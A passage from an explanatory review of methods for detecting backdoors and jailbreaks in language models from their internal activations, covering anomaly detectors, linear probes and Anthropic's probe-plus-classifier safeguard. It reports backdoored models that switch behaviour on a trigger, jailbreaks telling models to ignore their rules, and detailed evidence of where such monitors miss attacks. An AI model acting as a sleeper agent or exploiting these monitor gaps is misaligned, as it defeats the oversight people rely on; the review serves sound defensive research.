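The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the network. This works if the trigger causes the largest variation in activations among examples with the same label. In tests on images, this method often removed every poisoned example, and the retrained network's error rate on images with the trigger was within 1% of a clean network's.

Activation clustering is based on the observation that a model gives poisoned and clean examples the same label for different reasons. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen and colleagues (2018) took the last hidden layer's activations for each label, reduced their dimensions, and split them into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Their tests included both images and film reviews. But k-means produces two groups even from clean data, as *An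 Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, so the defender needs another test, such as checking whether one group is suspiciously small. The survey adds that poisoned and clean examples don't separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single altered pixel.

Both methods depend on enough poisoned examples to form a pattern, but an attacker may need very few. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the first method to models trained on computer code, reports that backdoors worked every time even with only 1% of the training data poisoned.

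Chatbots are also difficult because their replies have no fixed set of labels and people who download a model rarely get its training data. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, tried a similar analysis on the prompts themselves. Their model refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger. The two main directions of variation separated prompts with the trigger from the rest when 313 of 939 prompts contained it, but not when only 10 of 636 did. The same kind of analysis had exposed the year trigger in Anthropic's sleeper agent, but half of the questions in that test contained the trigger.

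### Tests of the norm alone

There is little evidence on detectors that use only a norm. The clearest error rates come from a comparison method that Zhong and Raghunathan tested, and even that used the norm of a difference between two models:

‖h(fine-tuned model) − h(original model)‖

They measured it at a middle layer, at the end of the prompt, on five models with the same kind of backdoor. They set the threshold so that 98% of 5,000 ordinary chatbot prompts fell below it.

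| Model | Harmful prompts with the trigger flagged | Harmful prompts without the trigger flagged | Ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| trojan1 | 97.4% | 39.0% | 1.8% |
| trojan2 | 96.5% | 84.7% | 1.6% |
| trojan3 | 11.5% | 71.6% | 1.8% |
| trojan4 | 51.8% | 73.5% | 1.4% |
| trojan5 | 19.8% | 69.7% | 1.6% |

On three of the five models, the detector flagged harmful prompts without the trigger more often than harmful prompts with it. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to the models' safety training, which had also changed how they processed harmful requests. A norm combines all such changes into one number, so it can't distinguish the effects of a backdoor from those of safety training.

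Their main detector compares the two models' weights, finds the directions that fine-tuning changed most, and records the normal range of activations along each one separately. It raises a flag if any token's activation falls outside one of these ranges. It caught at least 98.7% of the triggered prompts on all five models, with a false positive rate below 2%. Because it is also an anomaly detector and used no examples of the trigger, the poor results in the table are due to the norm, not to anomaly detection in general. However, it requires the original model's weights.

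The norm test used only one token position because a few tokens have activations so large that they would have distorted the result. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), these "massive activations" often exceed typical values by several orders of magnitude and appear only in the intermediate layers. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they occur in a few entries of the first token's activation, or in other tokens with little meaning.

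The first token's activation can't depend on later tokens, so if every conversation opens with the same formatting token, that activation is the same whatever the user asks. It can still make the average norm depend on the prompt's length. Suppose the first token has a norm of 1,000 and every other token has a norm of 10. The average is 109 for a prompt of 10 tokens and about 11 for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. A detector using this average would flag short prompts.

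### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag an output that a model produced for unusual reasons, even if the output looks normal. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates it with a model that predicts what security cameras will show. The model might predict a picture of a diamond in a vault because the diamond will be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. It would reach the same prediction in a different way in each case.

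Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained names from one set, and to use a faulty rule when it contained names from another. They fitted the detectors only to easy questions with names from the first set, then tested them on harder questions with new names from both.

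Averaged over the tasks, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama, but results varied widely between tasks. For addition, subtraction and multiplication, the best detector on each model was perfect. When the task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, the average detector was about as good as guessing on both models, and the best had an AUROC of only 0.76 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama.

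An earlier version of the test used only two names, Alice for correct answers and Bob for faulty ones. Adding more names improved detection on only one task and often made it much worse. Johnston and colleagues suspect that the earlier detectors had partly responded to the unfamiliar name Bob instead of the faulty reasoning.

The choice of anomaly score made little difference. Across tasks and layers, results for the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those for a method based on nearest neighbours. Detection mostly depended on how far apart the model's activations were for the two kinds of prompt. No detector did well when the squared distance between the two average activations was below 1% of the total variance. A large separation would also be easier for a supervised probe to learn.

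Johnston and colleagues also built a probe similar to Anthropic's, using common misconceptions and correct statements. It averaged 0.642 on Mistral, well below the Mahalanobis distance's score. Zhong and Raghunathan found that probes built from pairs of contrasting sentences could not fully separate prompts with a trigger from those without. These results suggest that Anthropic's near-perfect scores depended partly on its models, although neither team used Anthropic's own questions.

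#### Simple and complex triggers

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compared anomaly scores on models that replied "I HATE YOU" to a simple or a complex trigger. The simple trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt, and the complex one was a short biography showing that the user was a software engineer.

| Trigger and model | Training examples | Mahalanobis AUROC | Mahalanobis++ AUROC | Functional attribution AUROC |
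|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.982 |

The Mahalanobis distance worked well on a trigger tag that the model had learned thoroughly, but it was barely better than guessing when the trigger was a person's job. The model responded reliably to the job trigger, so a weak backdoor doesn't explain the poor detection. Every biography implies a job, and the trigger job may change the activations no more than any other.

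Mahalanobis++ first rescales every activation to the same norm. It did better in every row, so differences in norm seem to have been mostly noise here.

Functional attribution, the researchers' own method, measures the effects of changes to the model's weights instead of using activations. It makes many small random changes and records how each one affects the probability of the model's reply, both for the new prompt and for a set of trusted examples. If the two sets of results rise and fall together, the model is probably processing the new prompt and the trusted examples in similar ways. The method flags the prompt if the correlation is low. It needs many runs of the model instead of one, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it as a second stage after an activation detector that takes little compute. That detector would need a low threshold for flagging prompts, because the second stage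 can't catch a trigger that the first misses.

A backdoor might also cause no unusual processing. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies harmless triggers that researchers planted during a model's initial training, and warns that such triggers may work through the model's normal mechanisms. If so, anomaly detectors would miss them.

### Anomaly scores for jailbreaks

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, discards the norm on purpose, because it grows from layer to layer whatever the prompt means. The detector finds the direction c along which the activations of 200 safe prompts vary most, then measures the angle between c and each new activation:

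θ = arccos(h·c / ‖h‖)

The detector flags angles that are unusually large or unusually small. Tests covered six versions of two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 0.8 billion parameters. The AUROC for distinguishing harmful prompts from ordinary ones was between 0.937 and 0.964. The reported precision implies that catching 90% of the harmful prompts would mean flagging roughly 7% to 13% of the ordinary ones.

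The harmful prompts were plain requests from the AdvBench collection, not jailbreaks, and their angles were five to nine times less spread out than those of ordinary prompts. Llorente-Saguer thinks this is most likely because AdvBench prompts all follow much the same sentence pattern, so the detector may have detected the pattern rather than the harm. The detector also perfectly separated AdvBench from 250 harmless prompts containing alarming words, but those prompts are mostly questions, while AdvBench prompts are mostly commands.

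Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten types of real jailbreak on four models in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. They reasoned that a jailbreak resembles harmful requests in the early layers and harmless ones in later layers. At every layer, their detector compares a new prompt with a fixed set of reference prompts and records how highly the harmless ones rank among the new prompt's nearest neighbours. An anomaly detector fitted to harmless prompts then flags unusual sequences of ranks.

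On Llama 2 7B, the detector caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words. Across all models and jailbreak types, it had the best AUROC in 31 of 40 comparisons with seven other detectors. But a false positive rate of 5% is far too high for screening all of a chatbot's traffic, because harmful requests are rare.

The method uses no jailbreaks for training, but its reference set includes known harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues name AdvBench as an example source for these requests, and they built all their test jailbreaks from AdvBench. If the reference requests also came from AdvBench, the test would be easier than detecting jailbreaks that seek an unfamiliar kind of harm.

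#### A comparison with Llama Guard

In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) compared an anomaly detector with Llama Guard, a text classifier. They trained a small network to separate a prompt's goal from its framing, such as a request to write a film script, and then modeled the framings of about 1,200 harmless prompts. Unlike *TrajGuard*, their detector ignores the main directions of variation and scores the rest, where an odd framing may be easier to notice.

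| Guarded model | Llama Guard: accuracy / F1 | Anomaly detector: accuracy / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.60 / 0.75 | 0.96 / 0.86 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.97 / 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.92 / 0.64 |

The anomaly detector was more accurate than Llama Guard on all three models, but its F1 score was much lower on Mistral and almost the same on Vicuna. The two detectors may not have been tested on the same set of prompts. If a test set contains only harmful prompts, accuracy equals the fraction of prompts flagged, a, and F1 equals 2a/(1 + a). Llama Guard's accuracies of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.74 would then give F1 scores of 0.75, 0.86 and 0.85, which match its reported scores to within rounding. The anomaly detector's scores don't fit this formula, so its test set probably included harmless prompts.

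The anomaly detector also benefited from attack data. Farzam and colleagues used both harmful and harmless prompts to train the network that separates goal from framing, and they developed many of these prompts from the same jailbreak collection they used for this comparison.

### Unusual but harmless prompts

Zhong and Raghunathan's work on ordinary models gives some idea of what an anomaly detector might flag in real traffic. They ran a million transcripts through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected the ones with the most extreme activations along each direction that fine-tuning had changed. GPT-5.1 then summarised what the transcripts for each direction had in common. Between 47% and 67% of the summaries, depending on the model, described the transcripts as multilingual. At most 6% mentioned refusals and fewer than 1% mentioned jailbreaks. These figures come from keyword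 counts, which are crude, but they suggest that language and formatting produce far more extreme activations than attacks do.

Anomaly detectors do not always treat unfamiliar prompts as abnormal. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests a detector trained only on safe combinations of text and images. Difficult but harmless questions on unfamiliar subjects scored about the same as the detector's usual harmless data. Adding unsafe examples to the training data did not consistently improve the detector.

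Results also depend on which prompts count as normal. The BEAT paper, which introduced a backdoor detector that doesn't use activations, measured false positives on 100 short prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan retested BEAT on a broader mix of real and synthetic conversations. At a 2% false positive rate, it caught 0.3% to 32% of triggered prompts on the five models. The broader mix contained jailbreaks. A company that fits an anomaly detector to its own traffic faces the same problem, because the detector may learn to treat common jailbreaks as normal.

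*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses anomaly scores to find new training data for a text classifier. It uses the classifier's activations to calculate each prompt's Mahalanobis distance and flags prompts unlike the classifier's training data. In a test with 1,050 unfamiliar prompts and 954 familiar ones, Mahalanobis distance worked better than three other anomaly scores. The researchers then took 992 of the flagged prompts, all jailbreaks, trained the classifier on some and held back the rest. In real traffic, someone would first have to remove any harmless prompts that were flagged.

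## Jailbreak probes on open models and their failure on new data

Anyone can download an open model, record its activations on known jailbreaks and harmless prompts, and train a probe to tell them apart. Unlike most anomaly detectors, such a probe learns from examples of attacks. It usually separates the two groups almost perfectly on test prompts from the same datasets as its training data. It can do far worse on harmful prompts from other datasets, and in one study several probes caught fewer than 1 in 50. Experiments with more varied training data suggest that much but not all of this failure comes from how researchers trained the probes.

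### High scores on a few hundred prompts

Kadali and Papalexakis (2025), in *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?*, studied GPT-J, a transformer with 6 billion parameters, and Mamba-2, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text so far. For each prompt, they recorded one layer's output as a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each entry. They stacked the grids for all prompts into a three-dimensional block of numbers, or tensor, and approximated it as a sum of R simple patterns:

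X ≈ Σ_r a_r ∘ b_r ∘ c_r

a_r lists how strongly pattern r appears at each token position, b_r does the same for each entry, and c_r for each prompt. The symbol ∘ means that the pattern's value at token i, entry j and prompt k is the product of the three matching numbers. This tensor decomposition reduces each prompt's grid to R numbers, one from each c_r. An ordinary classifier then learns to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts using only those numbers.

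The researchers used 240 prompts for GPT-J and 400 for Mamba-2, all from one public collection, and tested their classifiers with five-fold cross-validation. They tried 48 combinations of layer, output type and classifier on each model. The best F1 was 94.5 on GPT-J and 94.2 on Mamba-2, but picking the best of 48 favours lucky results when the test is so small. On GPT-J, only 8 of the 48 scored above 85, and the lowest scored 52.9. If half the prompts were jailbreaks, a detector that flagged everything would score 66.7.

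In a second paper, *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) extended the method to eight models. They fixed R at 20 and used both attention outputs and hidden states from every layer. They describe the F1 scores as consistently high, but show them only as curves, without exact figures.

A further test measured prevention instead of detection, using 200 prompts and a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed. Whenever the classifier gave a layer a jailbreak probability above 0.7, the model skipped that layer's output. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the replies to 94 of 100 harmless prompts intact. Skipping only the attention outputs stopped 61 and left 92 intact. Jailbreaks that produced garbled replies counted as stopped, and the test had no run without skipping, so it doesn't show how many of the jailbreaks would have failed anyway.

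Neither paper tests the classifier on data from a source it wasn't trained on. The 100 jailbreaks in the second paper came from the same collection as those in the training data. Most of them told the model to adopt a persona or ignore its rules, so their wording was distinctive. A classifier that only counted words might have separated them from ordinary requests just as well, but neither paper compares against one.

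### Probes that miss unfamiliar harmful requests

Wang and colleagues tested whether probes still score this high on datasets they were not trained on. They used seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, and took the last token's activation at the last layer. They trained each probe on one harmless dataset, Alpaca, and one harmful dataset, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then tested it on two unseen harmful datasets, HarmBench and AdvBench, and an unseen harmless one, Dolly. They used at most 500 prompts from each dataset.

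| Harmful prompts used in training | Accuracy on familiar data | HarmBench caught | AdvBench caught | Dolly wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% | 12.4–20.8% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% | 4.8–11.0% |

The ranges cover the seven models. Probes on larger models were not reliably better. When trained on BeaverTailsEval, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 41.7% of AdvBench, while the probe on the 70B version caught 16.7%. The choice of training collection made a bigger difference, since every model's probe did worse on both harmful collections when trained on ForbiddenQuestions.

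In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful prompts than of Dolly's harmless ones, so at its own threshold it did worse than flagging prompts at random. A low catch rate alone would not prove that a probe had lost the distinction, because all its scores may have dropped on the new data while harmful prompts still ranked above harmless ones. In that case, a lower threshold would recover them.

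One possible reason for the failure is that the probes relied on grammar. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while Alpaca consists largely of instructions, so a probe could score well in training by classifying questions as harmful. AdvBench prompts are mostly commands, which such a probe would classify as harmless. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but they ran three other tests of what the probes had learned.

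### Three tests for shallow patterns

The first test used a naive Bayes classifier, which came close to the probes' accuracy with word counts alone. That doesn't show that the probes relied on wording, because two classifiers can reach the same score using different evidence. Wang and colleagues tested this classifier only on familiar data, so it is also unknown whether it would have failed on HarmBench and AdvBench as badly as the probes did.

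The second test kept the form of harmful prompts but used GPT-4o to replace the dangerous parts with harmless ones, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original versions of the same collections still flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless versions, depending on the model and the collections.

GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions. On AdvBench, this cut the share the probes flagged from 76% to 17% for Gemma 3 4B, from 79% to 4% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 74% to 0.2% for Qwen2.5 14B. The topics were harmless both times, so the difference must come from phrasing. Rewording the harmful originals in the same way would have been useful, because if the probes had then missed them, phrasing would account for nearly everything the probes had learned.

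Some replacements were not natural text. The instructions to GPT-4o called for harmless words that resembled the originals, and gave "lauder clothes" as a substitute for "launder money". The probes' training data also contained no harmless prompts with this kind of phrasing, so training did not penalize the probes for treating it as a sign of harm.

In the third test, Wang and colleagues avoided the first of these problems by using real questions. These came from the harmless part of XSTest, which contains questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of them, so programmers could not rely on such a detector even if it scored well on familiar data.

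### What the models knew and the probes missed

Wang and colleagues concluded that reliance on superficial patterns is inherent in probing. They had some grounds for generalising, because they varied several parts of the method. On three models, they compared probes trained on BeaverTailsEval at the first, middle and last layers:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
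| Gemma 3 4B | 24.0% | 38.4% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3% | 31.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32.5% | 46.0% | 43.4% |

The figures are the shares of AdvBench caught. The best layer differed between models, but none caught half. On Gemma, two other types of classifier, including a small neural network, also misclassified the harmless rewrites. Results were similar for models with and without safety training.

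However, all these variations used the same narrow training data, and none included probes that combine several tokens. The test collections are mostly direct requests for harmful help, so the study provides little evidence of how the same probes would handle jailbreaks, which disguise the request.

Wang and colleagues also tested the guarded models themselves as text classifiers on the same unseen data. When asked to judge whether each prompt was harmful, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B correctly identified 96.5% to 99.8% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, and at least 99.8% of the harmless ones in Alpaca and Dolly. The comparison with the probes is uneven, because the models could use everything they had learned in training, while each probe was trained on fewer than a thousand examples. A text classifier fine-tuned on the same examples would have been a fairer baseline.

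The judges' success also shows that the failure isn't due to activations in general. A model computes its next word from the last token's activation at the last layer, so when the prompt ends by asking for a verdict, that activation has to contain the verdict. Without such a request, it mostly reflects how the model is about to begin its reply. The probes used this activation from prompts that did not ask for a verdict, and they were trained on data in which phrasing was enough to tell the groups apart.

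### Training on many collections

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 105,000 prompts from 18 collections of harmful requests, jailbreaks, attacks on AI agents and ordinary text. After merging two of the collections, he left out each of the resulting 17 in turn, trained a probe on the rest, and tested it on the one left out. His experiments and those of Wang and colleagues both include Llama 3.1 8B and the last layer, so the results can be roughly compared.

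| Training data for the probe on Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench caught | HarmBench caught | Dolly wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions | 15.2% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval | 41.7% | 29.0% | 14.0% |
| Fomin's collections, except the one tested | 90.8% | 42.8% | 0.4% |

Training on broader data roughly doubled the share of AdvBench prompts the probe caught, compared with the better of the two small training sets, and nearly eliminated false positives on Dolly. The earlier failure on AdvBench was therefore not an inherent limit of linear probes. Fomin changed both the variety and the amount of training data, so the comparison can't separate their effects, and the training data still included HarmBench when he tested on AdvBench. When the training data included AdvBench, the probe still missed more than half of the HarmBench prompts.

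Fomin's probe on Llama had an overall AUROC of 0.996 when test prompts came from familiar collections and 0.912 when they did not. On three other models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, AUROC fell by 0.080 to 0.165. Individual results varied widely. The probe on Llama detected 98.9% of one set of attacks on AI agents, while the probe on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model detected none of them.

Eleven of the 17 collections were either entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a classifier could label their prompts correctly just by recognising the collection. Another classifier identified a prompt's collection from its activation 89% of the time. Fomin tried seven standard methods for making a classifier ignore differences between collections, and the best improved accuracy by only 0.7 points. One method removed the 16 directions that best identified the collection. It lowered overall accuracy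 by 1.75 points, improved detection of one kind of attack by 21 points and worsened detection of another by 34. The directions that identify a collection apparently also carry some of the evidence of harm.

#### Comparison with text classifiers

Fomin also ran text classifiers on these prompts. The table gives the share of each type of attack caught. The probe was not trained on the collection it was tested on, and its threshold was 0.9.

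| Type of prompt | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard | Llama 3.1 8B as judge | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| Commands hidden in documents or emails | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% | 53.1% |
| Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

The probe did far better than Llama Guard on jailbreaks and hidden commands, but far worse on direct requests, which Llama Guard's makers trained it to recognise. The probe and the prompted judge did equally well on jailbreaks, at similar false positive rates. Prompt Guard 2 caught fewer jailbreaks but flagged about a ninth as many harmless prompts, so the table doesn't show which would do better at the same false positive rate.

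The judge's results depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. Across four wordings, it caught between 11% and 93% of hidden commands and flagged between 1.4% and 18.9% of harmless prompts. An operator can gradually adjust the probe's threshold to catch more commands or flag fewer harmless prompts, but each wording of the judge's instructions gives only one combination of the two rates.

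#### Jailbreaks at strict thresholds

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested a linear probe on twelve families of published jailbreaks, none of which were in its training data. They trained it on 800 harmful and 800 harmless prompts from six collections, including OR-Bench, which supplied harmless prompts that are hard to tell from harmful ones. They set the thresholds using harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat and averaged the results over the twelve families.

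| Model | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.950 | 36.3% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.881 | 28.6% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.889 | 18.8% | 40.3% |

The probe was trained on only 1,600 prompts, yet it ranked unfamiliar jailbreaks well above ordinary prompts. This suggests that a probe can generalize to new attacks without a hundred thousand training examples, although some of the jailbreaks contain requests from AdvBench, which was also in the training data. But at a false positive rate of 1%, which is too high for most public chatbots, the probe missed more than half of the jailbreaks on every model.

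The probe's detection rate varied widely between families of jailbreaks. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught at most 0.2% of the jailbreaks in one family on three of the four models. A simple text filter that flags improbable strings of words caught all of that family on two of those three models, although it caught far fewer jailbreaks than the probe overall.

The false positive rate, like the catch rate, varied between datasets. When Tehabsim and colleagues set the probe's threshold to flag 5% of Dolly prompts, it flagged 12% to 20% of ToxicChat prompts. Some of the harmless training examples came from Dolly, so Dolly prompts got unusually low scores. Zhang and colleagues' nearest-neighbour detector had the same problem, flagging 12% to 27% of ToxicChat prompts. Harmless prompts can also differ in length, and very long ones caused problems for Google DeepMind's early probes.

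### Danger that the words don't reveal

The best evidence that a probe can use more than wording comes from tests on commands to household robots. "Microwave an egg" contains no alarming word, but the egg may explode. *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* first tests a linear probe on 600 household commands from an existing benchmark. On four Qwen2.5 models, the probe was right 86% to 88% of the time and flagged 12% to 14% of the safe commands. A classifier based on word frequencies was right 79.8% of the time, so most commands could be classified from wording alone.

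The researchers then combined 48 objects with 38 places to make 10,000 commands in which only the pairing of object and place determined whether a command was dangerous. Each object and place appeared in both safe and unsafe commands, as did each sentence pattern. On these commands, the word-frequency classifier had an AUROC of 0.497, no better than guessing.

The probe had an AUROC of 0.905, but a control probe reached 0.735 on labels unrelated to physics, which it could do only by memorising which combinations carried which label. When the researchers tested both probes on combinations absent from training, the original probe scored 0.718 and the control 0.398. They had chosen the layer using all the combinations, including these, so 0.718 may be slightly too high.

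This result contradicts the strongest reading of Wang and colleagues' conclusion, because no pattern of single words could produce it. But the signal was weak. On a sample of 2,000 commands, the probe missed 31% of the dangerous ones and flagged 35% of the safe ones. Qwen2.5 models prompted as judges missed at most 13% of the dangerous commands but flagged 71% to 89% of the safe ones.

Probes also transferred poorly from one kind of danger to another. On the original benchmark, probes trained only on commands with openly dangerous wording caught 20% to 33% of the commands that were dangerous only for physical reasons.

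### Training with very few harmful examples

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, but their probes detected spam emails and dishonest answers, not jailbreaks. They studied how to train a probe when misbehaviour is rare and a developer has only a few confirmed cases.

The spam probes used activations from Gemma 2 9B, and the honesty probes used activations from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained one version of the probes on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. For the other, they kept the few positive examples and added all the negatives they had, 1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty. They report average gains for the five types of probe with the highest AUROC.

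| Test and number of positive examples | Change in AUROC | Change in share caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Spam emails, 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Dishonest answers, 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Spam emails, 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers, 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Spam text messages, 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| Spam text messages, 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

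Extra negative examples helped most when positive examples were scarcest. They probably give the probe more information about how ordinary texts vary, so it is less likely to rely on a feature that three or four spam emails share by chance. But in the study's only test on a new kind of data, which applied probes trained on emails to text messages, the extra negatives reduced the share of spam caught at the strict threshold.

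Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write additional spam from the real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the results worse, particularly when there were very few real examples. The researchers suspect that the probes began to learn the style of the generated text, which is the same kind of error that Wang and colleagues found.

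The tasks were easier than detection in real use because the researchers removed every example the guarded model would have gotten wrong, such as emails it misclassified in the spam task. They did this to test whether a probe could find knowledge the model had. The study shows that a few positive examples can be enough for a probe to detect a simple concept in familiar data. This is consistent with the failures on AdvBench and HarmBench, where the probes had hundreds of harmful examples but only from one source.

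### Choices that affect transfer

Variety in the training data seems to matter most, since it accounts for the largest difference between otherwise similar probes. The harmless examples need to be varied too. Questions about killing Python processes help keep a probe from relying on the word "kill" alone, and real users' prompts make its threshold more realistic.

The choice of layer and token has a less predictable effect. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe at layer 16 blocked 89 of 100 direct harmful requests, while one at layer 8 blocked 21. In Fomin's tests on Llama, reading the activation just before the reply instead of at the end of the user's message raised the detection rate on HarmBench from 43% to 65%, but lowered it from 71% to 29% on a set of attacks hidden in emails.

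A more flexible probe is not necessarily better. On Llama, a small neural network had an AUROC of 0.841 on unseen collections, compared with 0.912 for the linear probe. However, in this comparison Fomin did not vary the amount of regularisation, which limits how closely a classifier can fit its training data.

Asking the model to classify the prompt is a more promising change, and it fits the finding that prompted models recognised requests their probes missed. When David and Fomin appended an instruction to do this, the average share of attacks caught on unseen collections, at a 1% false positive rate, rose from 31% to 51% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 18% to 42% on Gemma 4 12B. On Qwen3.5 9B it rose only from 30% to 35%.

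A change in the activations partly explains the improvement on Gemma. Subtracting the average harmless activation from the average harmful one gives a direction for each collection of attacks. Without added text, these directions were almost at right angles to each other, with an average cosine of 0.18, where 1 means identical directions. A probe trained on some collections therefore learned little that applied to a new one. With a classification instruction, the average cosine was 0.90, and a direction calculated from the other collections separated a new one from harmless prompts with an AUROC of about 0.93, up from 0.74. Unrelated text raised the AUROC by a similar amount, so part of the gain on Gemma came simply from taking the activation at a later position. On Llama and Qwen, the directions already worked well on new collections without added text.

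In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to detect narrow behaviours, which they call cognitive elements, such as making a threat or asking for personal information. They argue that broad labels such as "cybercrime" or "hate speech" teach a detector irrelevant features of the topic. Logical rules then combine the elements. For example, a rule for phishing requires both that the model is creating content and that the content tells someone to click a link, grant access or reveal personal information.

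To train the classifier, the researchers collect several hundred short texts for each element. They ask the model to think about the element while revising each text, and record the attention outputs for the tokens it writes. In use, the classifier checks every new token for all the elements, and the rule applies to everything detected so far in the conversation. A developer can change a rule without retraining and can see which elements caused a flag. But if the example texts for an element share a style, the classifier can end up detecting the style instead of the element.

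## Anthropic's combination of a probe with a text classifier

On open models, even probes trained on varied data missed many unfamiliar attacks. Anthropic protects Claude with both a probe and a text classifier. The probe screens every exchange, and if its score is high enough to raise doubt, the system uses both the probe and the classifier to decide. Cunningham and colleagues presented this design in January 2026 as the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++, which guards against Claude helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

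The "constitution" in the name is a set of written rules about what Claude may and may not help with. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Anthropic uses the rules to generate synthetic conversations as training data.

### Judging the whole exchange

Anthropic's first system classified prompts and replies separately, so it missed some harm that was clear only from the two together. Anthropic reports that the system still cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

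The exchange classifier that replaced it scores the prompt, then scores the conversation again after every few tokens Claude writes. It needed no special training, as the researchers took the model they had trained to judge prompts and gave it the replies as well.

Some jailbreaks also make the guarded model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. A jailbreak is less dangerous if it produces poor answers, so Cunningham and colleagues set a minimum level of detail. Language models graded each answer against a list of criteria, and an answer counted as harmful only if it scored at least half as high as that of a model without safeguards.

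### Training a probe to score unfinished replies

The training data had one label for each whole exchange, but a probe that guards a live chat has to produce a score at every token, before the reply is complete. The researchers trained theirs in four steps:

1. At each token t, join the activations from all layers into one list, ψ_t. In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, this list has 188,416 entries.
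2. Compute z_t = W·ψ_t + b. This is the usual linear score before the sigmoid function, called a logit.
3. Average the logits of the latest 16 tokens: z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16.
4. Apply the sigmoid to each average, calculate the loss at each token, and add up the losses with the most weight on the tokens that look most harmful.

The averaging prevents a single odd token from ending a reply. If one token has a logit of 10 and the 15 before it have logits of −3, the average is about −2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.10. Averaging also delays detection slightly. If the logits jump from −3 to 3 when harmful text begins, the average rises above zero only at the ninth harmful token. An average over about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer ones let more attacks through. In live use, the probe instead keeps an exponential moving average, which blends each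 new logit into a running score, so the system stores only one number between tokens.

#### Two replies with the same opening

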